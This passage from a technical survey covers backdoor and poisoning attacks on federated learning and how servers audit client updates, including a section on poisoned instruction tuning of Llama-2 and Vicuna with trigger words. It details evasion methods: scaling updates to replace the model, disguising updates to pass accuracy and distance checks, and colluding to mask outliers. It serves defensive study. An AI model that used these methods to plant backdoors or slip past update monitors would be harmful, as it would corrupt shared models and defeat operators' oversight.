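A client that only trains on mislabelled data has little influence, because averaging dilutes its update. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave 1,000 mislabelled copies of a single picture to one of ten clients, and the global model still classified the picture correctly. A lone attacker that writes its own update can enlarge it to offset the dilution.

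Suppose m equally weighted clients take part in a round and the attacker wants the next global model to be X. The server will compute

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\Delta_{mal} + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i\Big).$$

Setting this equal to X gives

$$\Delta_{mal} = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i .$$

Late in training, honest updates mostly reflect what is particular to each client's data, and they largely cancel out. The attacker can then ignore them and send the change it wants multiplied by m, the number of clients being averaged. With ten clients, moving the average by a vector of length 0.5 takes an update of length 5. If honest updates have lengths between 1 and 2, a simple length test will flag the attacker's update.

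Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this method model replacement. They tested it on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round, and on next-word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users as clients and 100 per round. The attacker multiplied its update by 100 in both tasks. CIFAR-10 needed the same factor despite its smaller rounds because the server applied only a tenth of the average update. After a single malicious update, the model made the chosen error almost 100% of the time, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Data poisoning by a single client in a single round had no effect.

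The error then faded as honest clients continued training. Errors planted in very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted near convergence tended to last. The error on green cars faded faster than one on cars in front of a striped wall, perhaps because honest clients had more pictures resembling green cars.

An attacker with several clients gets more chances to renew the error. In the word-prediction task, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of clients, or about eight, achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning would need far more clients than model replacement. The paper puts the number at 400 in its introduction but at 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in its results.

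Enlarging an update does not always help this much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying weights by 5 or 10 made a backdoor attack only slightly more successful and reduced ordinary accuracy.

### One malicious client and two checks

Bhagoji and colleagues asked whether a single attacker could also avoid detection. In their main experiment, ten clients with similar data trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, all taking part in every round. The attacker controlled one client and tried to make the model classify a particular sandal as a sneaker, enlarging that client's update tenfold. By the fourth round, the global model gave the sandal the wrong label with 99% confidence, and it still reached good accuracy on the remaining data.

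They then assumed that the server might run two checks:

- **Validation accuracy.** The server adds one client's update to the global model and tests the result on held-out data. It flags the client if that model is much less accurate than the one built from everyone else's updates.
- **Distance from other updates.** The server measures how far a client's update lies from each of the others. It flags the client if its range of distances differs too much from the ranges among the rest.

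Both checks could expose an update that was simply enlarged. With the tolerance set at ten percentage points, it failed the accuracy check in every round. The attackers then trained the update to pass both checks by also using correctly labelled data and penalising distance from the other clients' average update in the previous round. They enlarged only the part of the update that planted the error. This version passed the accuracy check in ten of 15 rounds. A further version, which alternated between planting the error and making the update look normal, passed in almost every round, and its distances overlapped with those of honest clients.

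The disguise delayed the attack by a round or two. Attackers could avoid most of this delay by estimating the other clients' combined update from the previous round and adjusting their own update to account for it. The table gives the global model's confidence in the wrong label.

| Attack | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged update, no disguise | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Alternating version | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
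| Alternating version with estimate | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Robust aggregation did not stop the attack either. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the coordinate-wise median, an attacker that did not enlarge its update achieved about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

The task was easy in that the attacker had to change the model's answer for only one picture, but hard because honest clients with similar data submit similar updates, so a malicious one stands out. When honest clients hold different data, the accuracy check becomes much less useful. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 further rounds on a CIFAR-10 model that had already reached 91% accuracy, and 28 of the 100 honest clients submitted a model no better than random guessing at least once.

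### What a length limit costs the attacker

If the server caps the length of each update at S, one attacker among m equally weighted clients can move the global model by at most S/m per round. With ten clients and a cap of 2, the limit is 0.2. An attacker who needs a change of 0.5 must control three clients in the same round, spread the change over several rounds while honest clients' updates counteract it, or find a smaller change that produces the same error.

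The smallest change that can plant an error depends on the error. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted different endings for a sentence about pasta from Astoria and measured the length of the enlarged update for each.

| Sentence | Length of update |
|---|---|
| pasta from Astoria is palatable | 89.5 |
| pasta from Astoria is delicious | 53.3 |
| pasta from Astoria looks delicious | 45.7 |
| pasta from Astoria is amazing | 37.3 |
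| pasta from Astoria tastes delicious | 26.7 |

The update needed to plant an error is shorter when the planted word is common and when the opening that precedes it is unusual. A limit on update length therefore rules out some errors but not others. Keeping the limit secret does not help much, because the auditor cannot reject most honest clients, and an attacker can therefore assume that the limit lies near the upper end of honest lengths.

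Attackers can also split the change to the model among several clients. When five of the 100 clients in a round did this, each update had a normal length and the model still made the chosen error half the time. In a separate test with 1,000 clients per round, the server clipped updates and added Gaussian noise to the result. The attack still worked when at least 5% of the round's clients were malicious, and clipping and noise strong enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

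*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same two defences. The experiments used the digits in EMNIST, a dataset of handwriting from 3,383 people, with one person per client and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of certain writers as 1s. Unlike in earlier studies, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack. The attacker knew the length limit and trained its model to stay within it.

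In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack, even with one attacker in every round, and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. By the S/m rule, the attacker could then change the model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little noise made it considerably more effective. The attack also weakened as the attacker targeted more writers and as the share of malicious clients fell below 1%. Without a length limit, however, a single malicious update near convergence can be enough to plant the error.

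*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to text. On EMNIST, the undefended model made the chosen error about 88% of the time after 300 rounds. A limit of 5 with weak noise reduced this to 16%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The defences worked less well on text. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative, the error rate was still about 43% with a limit of 15, and 35% when noise was also added. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 left the error rate between 60% and 70% for three different errors.

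### Errors on rare inputs

Sun and colleagues' honest clients could correct the error because they had the right examples. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues studied what happens when honest clients lack such examples. Their attackers chose inputs x from the tail of the data distribution, where the probability P(x) is non-zero but no greater than a small p. Besides using the airline's planes, they tried to make the model read handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

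The attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, but much weaker when they held 90%. An attacker had to mix rare examples with ordinary ones, because too few rare examples had little effect and too many could make the update unusually long.

The study tested norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, weak noise and a defence based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). One attacker took part in every tenth round. Attackers who controlled their own training and kept their updates short got past all five defences. Krum sometimes helped the attack by choosing the malicious update. Clipping and the geometric median slowed attackers who could only alter their data, but did not stop them. On images, Krum and Multi-Krum blocked this weaker attacker, but they also rejected updates from honest clients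 who held correctly labelled pictures of the same planes.

*Attack of the Tails* found that noise could also remove the error but reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that noise reduced accuracy, whereas Sun and colleagues found that a small amount had almost no effect on it.

Clipping more likely failed because of the choice of inputs than because of a looser length limit. On EMNIST, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues clipped updates to a length of 2, with 30 clients per round, while Sun and colleagues had stopped their attack with a limit of 3. The two limits are only roughly comparable, because lengths depend on the network and the training settings. Few honest updates counteract an error on Swedish church records, so small malicious changes can accumulate over many rounds. A length limit restricts how fast an attacker can move the model, and it works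 best when honest updates counteract the attacker's changes.

### How hard backdoors are to detect in theory

*Attack of the Tails* also contains three mathematical results. The first connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies them. If alterations of size at most ε can fool a network on a set of k inputs, then changing the weights of one layer can produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs and leave the answers on all other training data intact. The change required is no larger than

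$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, and is small when some examples look nearly alike to the layer. Attacking four times as many inputs doubles the bound. The proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, so a fully connected network trained on 50,000 pictures would need a layer at least 50,000 units wide. Few networks meet that condition, though the result does suggest why large models have room for hidden errors. In the experiments, wider networks were indeed easier to attack.

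The second result concerns an inspector who has the finished network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input. Deciding whether the two ever disagree is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. According to the third result, an error can occupy such a tiny region of the input space that a gradient-guided search will almost certainly miss it. The example in the proof sketch does not work as printed, because it uses the inputs whose coordinates average at least 1/2, which make up half of the space. Raising the threshold to 3/4 fixes this. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with uniformly random brightness, the region then makes up less than 1 part in 10⁴² of the space.

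Both hardness results concern the worst case of searching a finished model for an unknown error. An auditor of client updates can instead compare several updates computed from the same starting model and look for one that differs from the rest, without knowing what error it would cause, so neither result implies that the auditor must fail.

### Language models and other large pretrained models

Organisations that adapt a large language model together usually leave most of its weights fixed. Each client trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and sends only that. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied this arrangement with ten clients that trained Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, two language models from 2023, to answer questions. All the clients were honest, but some had unknowingly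 collected poisoned examples from public sources. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string of letters.

When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread over all the clients, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 93% to more than 99% of cases. Poisoning 2% of the data still gave a success rate above 70%. The attack did not require enlarging any update. If a share ρ of clients hold poisoned data, and a fraction λ of each affected update points towards the error, then a fraction ρλ of the average does. With one affected client in ten, the average keeps only a tenth of the effect, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with more than 60% when four in ten were affected.

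Krum and FreqFed (which analyses the frequency components of updates) kept the success rate close to zero in the experiments as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. Above half, every defence failed, as one would expect of methods that rely on an honest majority. The abstract therefore overstates the results when it calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

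Zhao and colleagues used their knowledge of which clients were affected to measure how strongly each round's combined update pointed towards the error. The signal rose quickly, peaked and then faded, because the poisoned examples no longer change a model that has already learned the error. After that, affected clients send updates that look like those from other clients, so an auditor who starts late may find no trace of the error in them even though the model already contains it.

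There is still little research on deliberately malicious clients in this setting, and *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored. For models that combine images and text, *ShadowFPT* (2026) presents an attack on federated prompt tuning, in which clients train and send only a short prompt while the main network stays fixed. The malicious prompts remained close to those from honest clients, and the attack worked whether the clients tuned prompts for text, images or both.

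## Choosing what to measure in an update

To judge whether an update is unusual, an auditor has to know how much honest updates normally vary and in which directions. One round has too few clients to show this for every parameter. In the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, fully describing how the parameters vary together takes about 1.4 trillion numbers, one for each pair, but fifty updates show variation along at most 49 directions. When there are at least as many parameters as clients, the Mahalanobis distance is usually the same for every client, however blatant an attack is. The same happens with two clients and one parameter, because both values are always equally far from their mean.

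Ordinary distance needs no such account, but it depends mostly on the layers that vary most. In *FedMID*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) collected updates from 20 clients with dissimilar data and found that the early blocks of an image-recognition network varied much more between clients than the last ones. Suppose 100,000 early weights typically change by 0.01 each and 1,000 final weights by 0.001. The two parts of the update have lengths of about 3.2 and 0.03. An attacker who makes the final weights change ten times as much lengthens the whole update by only 0.5%.

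Parameters are also an imperfect guide to what a model does. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the model's parameters but not its outputs. Han and colleagues trained five copies of one model on the same pictures in different random orders. The copies' parameters drifted apart, but the relations between their internal outputs changed little. Full reorderings are unlikely within a round because clients start from the same model and train briefly, but drift alone can make honest clients look dissimilar.

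Auditors therefore reduce each update to a few features, and each choice makes some attacks visible and hides others.

### Length, direction and signs

The length of an update Δ, written $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity compares its direction with that of a reference vector r:

$$\cos(\Delta, r) = \frac{\Delta \cdot r}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

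The cosine similarity between a client's update and a reference vector is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The reference can be the previous round's combined update, the median of the current updates, or an update that the server computes from trusted data. Another simple feature is the share of the update's entries that are positive.

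Suppose a model has three parameters, the reference is (2, −2, 1), and four clients send these updates:

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine similarity | Positive entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 |
| Honest | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 |
| Malicious, scaled | (5, −10, 10) | 15 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 |
| Malicious, reversed | (−2, 1, −2) | 3 | −0.89 | 1 of 3 |

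The first client's cosine is (4 + 2 + 2)/(3 × 3) = 0.89. If the auditor flags updates more than twice the median length, it catches the scaled update but misses the reversed one, and flagging negative cosines does the opposite. Neither rule catches (2, −2, −1), which has length 3 and cosine 0.78 but moves the third parameter the wrong way.

An update's length exposes strong noise and model replacement, but misses sign flipping at normal length. It also misses the small-shift attack and Min-Max, because their updates stay within the honest range. Cosine similarity exposes sign flipping, and it exposes Min-Max when the malicious update points opposite the honest mean, but it misses scaling and many backdoors. Yang, Gu and He note in *DeMAC* that training on heavily poisoned data mainly changes an update's direction. If several clients each plant part of a backdoor trigger, neither direction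 nor length changes much.

The reference update matters as much as the formula used to compare client updates with it. In *FLARE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested FLTrust, a defence that weights clients by the cosine similarity between their updates and one computed from trusted data. FLTrust did well on two of three datasets. On the third, which contains images of eight types of tissue from colorectal cancer samples, the model had only about 11% accuracy under untargeted attacks, no better than guessing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity loses its meaning when a model has a huge number of parameters. A poor reference is another possible cause, since the server held only ten clean images, all of one class.

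The share of positive entries in an update can reveal the small-shift attack, which submits μ + zσ. Late in training, honest updates often vary so much that σ exceeds the size of μ for most parameters. With z = 1, nearly every entry in the malicious update is then positive, compared with about half in an honest one. The attacker can restore the balance by subtracting zσ instead of adding it for a random half of the parameters. The share also doesn't detect scaling, which leaves all signs unchanged, or the reversal of an update with 50% positive entries, which leaves the share at 50%.

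### Changes in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class, so its changes show which labels a client trained on. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, derived the effect of a single example. Let R be the input to the last layer, $p_r$ the probability the model gives to class r, and j the example's label. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for row r is

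$$g_r = \begin{cases}(p_r - 1)\,R & \text{if } r = j\\ p_r\,R & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A training step therefore moves the labelled class's row in one direction and every other row in the opposite direction. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the label is the first class, the rows move by 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 times ηR, where η is the step size. When a malicious client relabels 7s as 1s, training on those pictures moves the rows for 7 and 1 in the opposite directions from training on an honest client's 7s.

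FedGrad sums the changes in each row, then compares clients by the cosine similarity of these sums and of the changes in the biases (the constants added for each class). In one illustration with ten clients, the three malicious ones had similar sums, while the sums of honest clients with dissimilar data varied widely. A lone attacker has no other malicious client to resemble, and honest clients who hold the same classes can also resemble each other. The complete defence adds two filters and a record of earlier rounds. Nguyen and colleagues report that it identified almost all malicious clients and kept the backdoor's success rate below 8%.

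DeMAC measures the length of the last layer's gradient. Near convergence, honest clients have short gradients because they have little left to learn, whereas a client still planting an error has a longer one. The server needs a labelled validation set, because it waits until the global model's accuracy on that set has stabilised before removing the clients with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues also assume the server knows how many clients in the round are malicious.

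On CIFAR-10 with moderately dissimilar clients, DeMAC held the success rate of a model-replacement backdoor to 5%. With very dissimilar clients, the rate was 99.98%, but it fell to 2.4% when the attack began 200 rounds later. On MNIST, slightly loosening the convergence test cut the rate from 99.8% to 1.3%. The failures seem to come from starting the audit too late, not from the measurement.

Yang and colleagues also claim that scaling an update cannot change its score. Their proof uses the gradient on the client's own data, which the server cannot compute. If the server derives the score from the update it receives, an attacker can lower the score by shrinking the update.

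An auditor that measures only the last layer misses any attack confined to earlier layers. FedLNS instead measures the normalisation layers, and another approach measures fragments of convolutional kernels.

### Principal components and random projection

Principal components are the directions along which a round's updates differ most. With 50 clients, the server can compute them from a 50-by-50 table of inner products between updates, without comparing every pair of parameters. It describes each update by its position along the first few components. Several attackers who push hard in the same direction show up in these positions because their push is a main source of variation. The first few components leave out attacks along directions with little variation, which may include a small backdoor from one client when honest clients hold very different data.

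Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, DnC, applies this idea by looking for outliers along the main direction of variation in a random sample of coordinates. Han and colleagues tested it with 10,000 sampled coordinates and gave it the expected number of attackers. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, DnC raised accuracy under random label flipping from 67.8% to 72.4%. Under the small-shift attack, accuracy was 54.5% with DnC and 71.6% with plain averaging. Han and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of honest clients.

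A random projection chooses directions without using the data. The server multiplies each update by a random matrix to get k numbers. With suitably scaled Gaussian entries, the squared length of the result typically differs from the original by a relative error of $\sqrt{2/k}$, or 10% for k = 200, whatever the size of the model. The same error applies to the squared distance between two updates, so the auditor can still recognise an update far from the others. Projection also reduces the computation needed to check encrypted updates. It doesn't help the auditor detect attacks that ordinary distance would miss, such as Min-Max.

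Sampling coordinates takes even less computation but is poor at detecting concentrated attacks. If an attacker changes 100 of a million parameters, a random sample of 10,000 contains one of them on average.

### Reconstruction error from an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. After training on normal examples, it tends to reconstruct similar inputs well and unusual ones badly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, used the reconstruction error as a feature.

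The server first uses public data to train the same kind of model as the clients, recording the weights after every step. It then trains a variational autoencoder on a random sample of the coordinates from each record. The autoencoder compresses each sample to a random point in 100 dimensions. In each federated round, the server passes the same kind of sample from every client through the autoencoder and rejects clients whose reconstruction error exceeds the round's average.

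In the experiments, 20 to 50 of the 100 clients in each round were malicious. The method's F1 score, which is 1 when it flags every attacker and nobody else, was between 0.97 and 1.00 against noise and sign flipping. Against backdoors, it was 0.87 on FEMNIST, 0.93 on Sentiment140 and 1.00 on MNIST. The autoencoder learned what was normal from outside data, so malicious clients could not change that standard even when they made up half the round. However, the public data in these tests were the datasets' own test examples, which match client data more closely than the data most servers could obtain.

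The threshold suits rounds with many attackers. If 99 honest clients have errors around 1 and one attacker has an error of 11, the average is about 1.1, and the rule wrongly rejects any honest client above that. In a round without attackers, it still rejects every client above the average. Li and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy only slightly when all clients were honest, but an operator could not treat a rejection as evidence against a client.

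They also argue that an attacker's update must be either harmless or conspicuous. Their analysis covers a simple linear model, and the small-shift attack is a counterexample.

### Representations of test inputs

FLARE compares how the clients' models process a few test pictures. The server needs about ten clean inputs, which it can get from a trusted client, and proceeds as follows:

1. It adds each update to the global model to rebuild that client's model.
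2. It feeds the inputs to every model and records the output of the second-to-last layer, which has 128 numbers per input in the paper's image networks.
3. For every pair of clients, it measures how much the two sets of outputs differ.
4. Each client's model "votes" for the half of the models nearest to it, and clients with more votes receive more weight in the average.

For step 3, FLARE uses the maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so it is near zero when the sets are alike. FLARE counts votes instead of averaging the discrepancies because colluding attackers with nearly identical outputs could otherwise lower each other's averages.

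A client with c votes receives a weight proportional to $e^{c}$, so having two fewer votes cuts its influence to about a seventh. This can penalise honest clients whose data is slightly unusual. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.0%, compared with 69.6% under plain averaging.

With one malicious client in ten, FLARE reduced the success rate of backdoors triggered by natural features to zero on all three image datasets. Under plain averaging, the rate ranged from 8% to 92%. In another test, the attacker knew the defence and trained its model to produce honest-looking representations. The attacker avoided detection in two of about 20 rounds, but the backdoor did not work in those rounds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found detection difficult once attackers made up more than 30% of clients. They also tested clients with dissimilar data, but every client held at least eight of the ten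 classes.

FLARE cannot detect an attack that changes only the last layer, because the second-to-last layer's outputs stay exactly as they were in the global model. Its pairwise comparisons also limit how many clients it can handle. They took 3.2 seconds for ten clients and 28.3 seconds for 50. Fitting a linear and a quadratic term to these two times and extrapolating gives about 43 hours for a round of 5,000.

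### Intermediate outputs on random noise

FedMID feeds random Gaussian noise to the clients' models, so it needs no test data. Some networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages stored during training. Those averages do not fit noise, so the server uses the noise batch's own averages.

In FedMID, the server measures the distance between a client model's outputs at each layer for every pair of noise inputs. The resulting table shows which inputs produce similar outputs, and reordering the hidden units does not change it. The server includes the model's final outputs to catch attacks confined to the last layer. A client's score for each layer is the median difference between its table and those of the other clients. The server rescales the scores so that every layer counts equally, then averages them for each client. The half of the clients with the most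 normal scores keep full weight, and the most anomalous client gets none, even in a round without attackers.

Han and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, four of them malicious, with ten clients taking part in each round. The attackers taught the model to respond to a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in percent.

| Defence | What it measures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
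|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing | 50.9 | 48.1 | 96.1 |
| Multi-Krum | Distance | 40.4 | 0.6 | 19.0 |
| FLTrust | Cosine similarity | 43.4 | 44.1 | 96.3 |
| DnC | Main direction of variation | 36.0 | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| FedMID | Intermediate outputs | 11.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

FLTrust's use of cosine similarity helped little here, even though its server had 100 genuine training examples. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the rate stayed between about 21% and 23% under all five methods, so that dataset does not distinguish them. FedMID also did no better than averaging against the small-shift attack on CIFAR-10, reaching 71.4% accuracy compared with 71.6% for averaging. Attackers who knew how FedMID worked lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74.8% to 70.5% by imitating the global model's outputs while flipping labels at random.

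### How many features to keep

Adding features can hide an attack that a shorter list would reveal. Suppose an attack shifts one feature by four standard deviations, and the auditor adds up the squared deviations of all p features. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the total for an honest update averages p and typically varies by $\sqrt{2p}$, while the attack adds 16. That is 8 times the typical variation with 2 features, 1.6 times with 50, and 0.8 times with 200, which is too small to notice.

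Real features are also correlated, and the auditor has to estimate their spread and correlation from the same few clients. Five features require 15 such estimates, while 50 features require 1,275. In a round of 50 clients, the estimates for five features are far more reliable.

Measuring only a few projections leaves most of the update unchecked. If the auditor keeps ten fixed projections of the digit-reading network's update, an attacker who knows them can move the model in 1,663,360 independent directions without changing any of the ten numbers. The auditor can make these directions harder to exploit by drawing new random projections after the updates arrive, but an attack that is small compared with the variation among honest updates will still pass.

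## Testing updates by Mahalanobis distance

Once an auditor has reduced each update to a few features, it needs a threshold for how far an update can be from the rest before it is flagged. Euclidean distance works poorly here because features differ in scale and tend to move together. For example, a client that trains for longer usually changes both the early and the late layers more. An update with a large change in the early layers and a small one in the late layers may therefore be unusual, even if each change is common on its own.

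The Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, accounts for both scale and correlation. For an update with feature vector x, its square is

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where μ is the mean of the features over honest clients and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose the auditor measures the changes in the early and late layers and standardises both, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the formula becomes

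$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the centre in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.2/0.19 = 1.05 and 3.8/0.19 = 20. This is because, among honest clients, the sum of the two features has a variance of 3.8, while their difference has a variance of 0.2. The point (1, 1) has a sum of 2, which is typical, and (1, −1) has a difference of 2, which is very rare.

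### From features to a flag

For a round of n clients with p features each, the auditor works as follows:

1. It averages the feature vectors to get the mean $\bar x$.
2. It computes the sample covariance matrix $S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{T}$.
3. It inverts S.
4. It computes $d_i^2 = (x_i-\bar x)^{T}S^{-1}(x_i-\bar x)$ for each client.
5. It flags every client whose $d_i^2$ exceeds a threshold.

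Changing a feature's units, or replacing the features with linearly independent combinations of them, does not change the Mahalanobis distances. The auditor therefore does not have to decide how to weight an update's length against its cosine similarity.

The usual threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of p squared independent standard Gaussian variables. With two features, an honest client's squared distance exceeds t with probability $e^{-t/2}$, so the 1% threshold is −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. The squared distance of the point (1, 1) is far below this threshold, while that of (1, −1) is well above it and would be matched or exceeded by an honest client about once in 22,000 tests. The 1% threshold is 15.09 with five features and 23.21 with ten.

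This threshold is exact only if the honest features are jointly Gaussian and the auditor knows their true mean and covariance. The squared distance of an honest client averages p for any distribution, so at most a share p/t of honest clients can exceed t. With two features and a threshold of 9.21, this upper bound is 22%, while the actual share for Gaussian data is 1%. Features such as length cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, so taking their logarithms may work better.

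The 1% also applies to each client separately, so even when all 50 clients are honest, the auditor will flag at least one in about 40% of rounds. To keep the chance of any false positive in a round near 1%, the auditor can test each client at 1%/50 = 0.02%, which raises the threshold for two features to 17.0. The point (1, −1) still exceeds that, but weaker attacks will pass. In *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011) warn that skipping this correction can make an investigation impractical when there are many cases to check and few real outliers, as in their example of searching European trade data for fraud.

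### The ceiling in small rounds

The auditor rarely knows the true mean and covariance, so it estimates them from the round itself. The client under test then helps to set the standard for its own test. Suppose nine clients report 0 for some feature and the tenth reports t. The mean is t/10, the sample variance is t²/10, and the tenth client's squared distance is

$$\frac{(0.9\,t)^2}{0.1\,t^2} = 8.1 .$$

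The t cancels out, so a value of a million is no more suspicious than a value of 1.

The same ceiling applies to any number of features. Let X be the table of all clients' features after subtracting the means, with one row per client, and let $H = X(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}$. Then $d_i^2 = (n-1)H_{ii}$. The matrix H is a projection, and because every column of X sums to zero, it projects onto directions perpendicular to the vector of ones. Adding the projection onto that vector, whose diagonal entries are all 1/n, gives another projection. No diagonal entry of a projection can exceed 1, so $H_{ii} \le 1 - 1/n$ and

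$$d_i^2 \le \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}.$$

With ten clients, the ceiling on the squared distance is 8.1, so an auditor that uses two features and the 1% chi-squared threshold of 9.21 can never flag a client. To flag a client at the 1% level, however extreme its update, the auditor needs at least 12 clients for two features, 18 for five and 26 for ten.

The correct threshold for estimated values is lower. As Cerioli and colleagues and *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) both set out, Gaussian data then give squared distances that follow a beta distribution scaled to end at the ceiling:

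$$d_i^2 \sim \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}\,\text{Beta}\!\left(\frac p2, \frac{n-p-1}{2}\right).$$

In *Appropriate Critical Values*, Penny (1996) gives an equivalent formula and rejects one that others had recommended. For ten clients and two features, the rejected formula sets the 1% threshold at 19.5, more than twice the largest possible squared distance.

The auditor can instead estimate the mean and covariance for each client's test from the other clients. This removes the ceiling, but distances vary more because the estimates are independent of the client being tested, so the threshold has to be higher. The table gives 1% thresholds for one client and two features.

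| Clients in round | Largest possible d², client included | Threshold, client included | Threshold, client left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 5.93 | 24.2 |
| 20 | 18.1 | 7.55 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 48.0 | 8.55 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 8.88 | 9.86 |

Leaving the client out gives a test with the same power as including it and using the correct threshold. Each distance is an increasing function of the other, so the two tests flag exactly the same clients. In practice, leaving the client out helps because a blatant attack then gets a very large distance. It requires a separate estimate for each client, but this takes little computation when there are few features.

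Adding features makes the problem worse. The diagonal entries of H sum to the number of independent directions in which the clients vary, which is at most n − 1. With n − 1 or more features, the clients usually vary in n − 1 independent directions. (With n or more features, S has no inverse, so the auditor has to use a substitute called the pseudo-inverse.) The n diagonal entries then sum to n − 1, and none can exceed (n − 1)/n, so they must all equal (n − 1)/n and every client gets the same distance, whatever it sent.

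Identical updates are an exception. If two attackers among ten clients send the same vector and the auditor uses nine or more features, each attacker gets a squared distance of 3.6 and each of the eight honest clients gets 8.1. An auditor that rejected the updates with the largest distances would therefore reject honest clients and keep the attackers.

### How attackers mask each other

Several attackers can hide one another even when there are plenty of clients and few features. Suppose honest values of a feature have mean 0 and variance s², and a share e of clients all send the value t. The mean over all clients is et and the variance is (1 − e)s² + e(1 − e)t². The squared distance of a malicious client is therefore

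$$d^2 = \frac{(1-e)^2t^2}{(1-e)s^2 + e(1-e)t^2} = \frac{(1-e)\,t^2}{s^2+e\,t^2} < \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

As t grows, the squared distance approaches the limit but never reaches it. When 10% of clients collude, the limit is 9, so their updates never appear more than three standard deviations from the mean, and when 20% collude, the updates never appear more than two standard deviations away.

The limit stays the same with several features, because t²/s² in the formula becomes the attackers' squared distance under the honest mean and covariance, but the chi-squared threshold rises with each added feature. If colluding attackers who send identical updates make up more than the share of clients in the last column of this table, a 1% test can't flag them, no matter how far their updates are from the honest mean.

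| Features | 1% threshold | Share needed to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.63 | 13.1% |
| 2 | 9.21 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 15.09 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 23.21 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 76.15 | 1.3% |

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across this effect in data from more than 600,000 disk drives. They wanted to find disks that were much busier than the others in their group, and noticed that no disk ever scored more than 3.474 standard deviations from its group's mean. Every group had 14 disks, and the ceiling for one outlier among 14 is 13/√14 = 3.474. They proved that k identical outliers among n values can score at most

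$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}} .$$

For three bad disks in a group of 14, the maximum score is 1.85. The system tolerated two failed disks per group but lost data if a third failed, so the test was least able to flag bad disks when the risk of data loss was highest. Chamness and Traylor say that five outliers could reach a score of 4 in a sample of 55, but their formula gives a sample size of 86.

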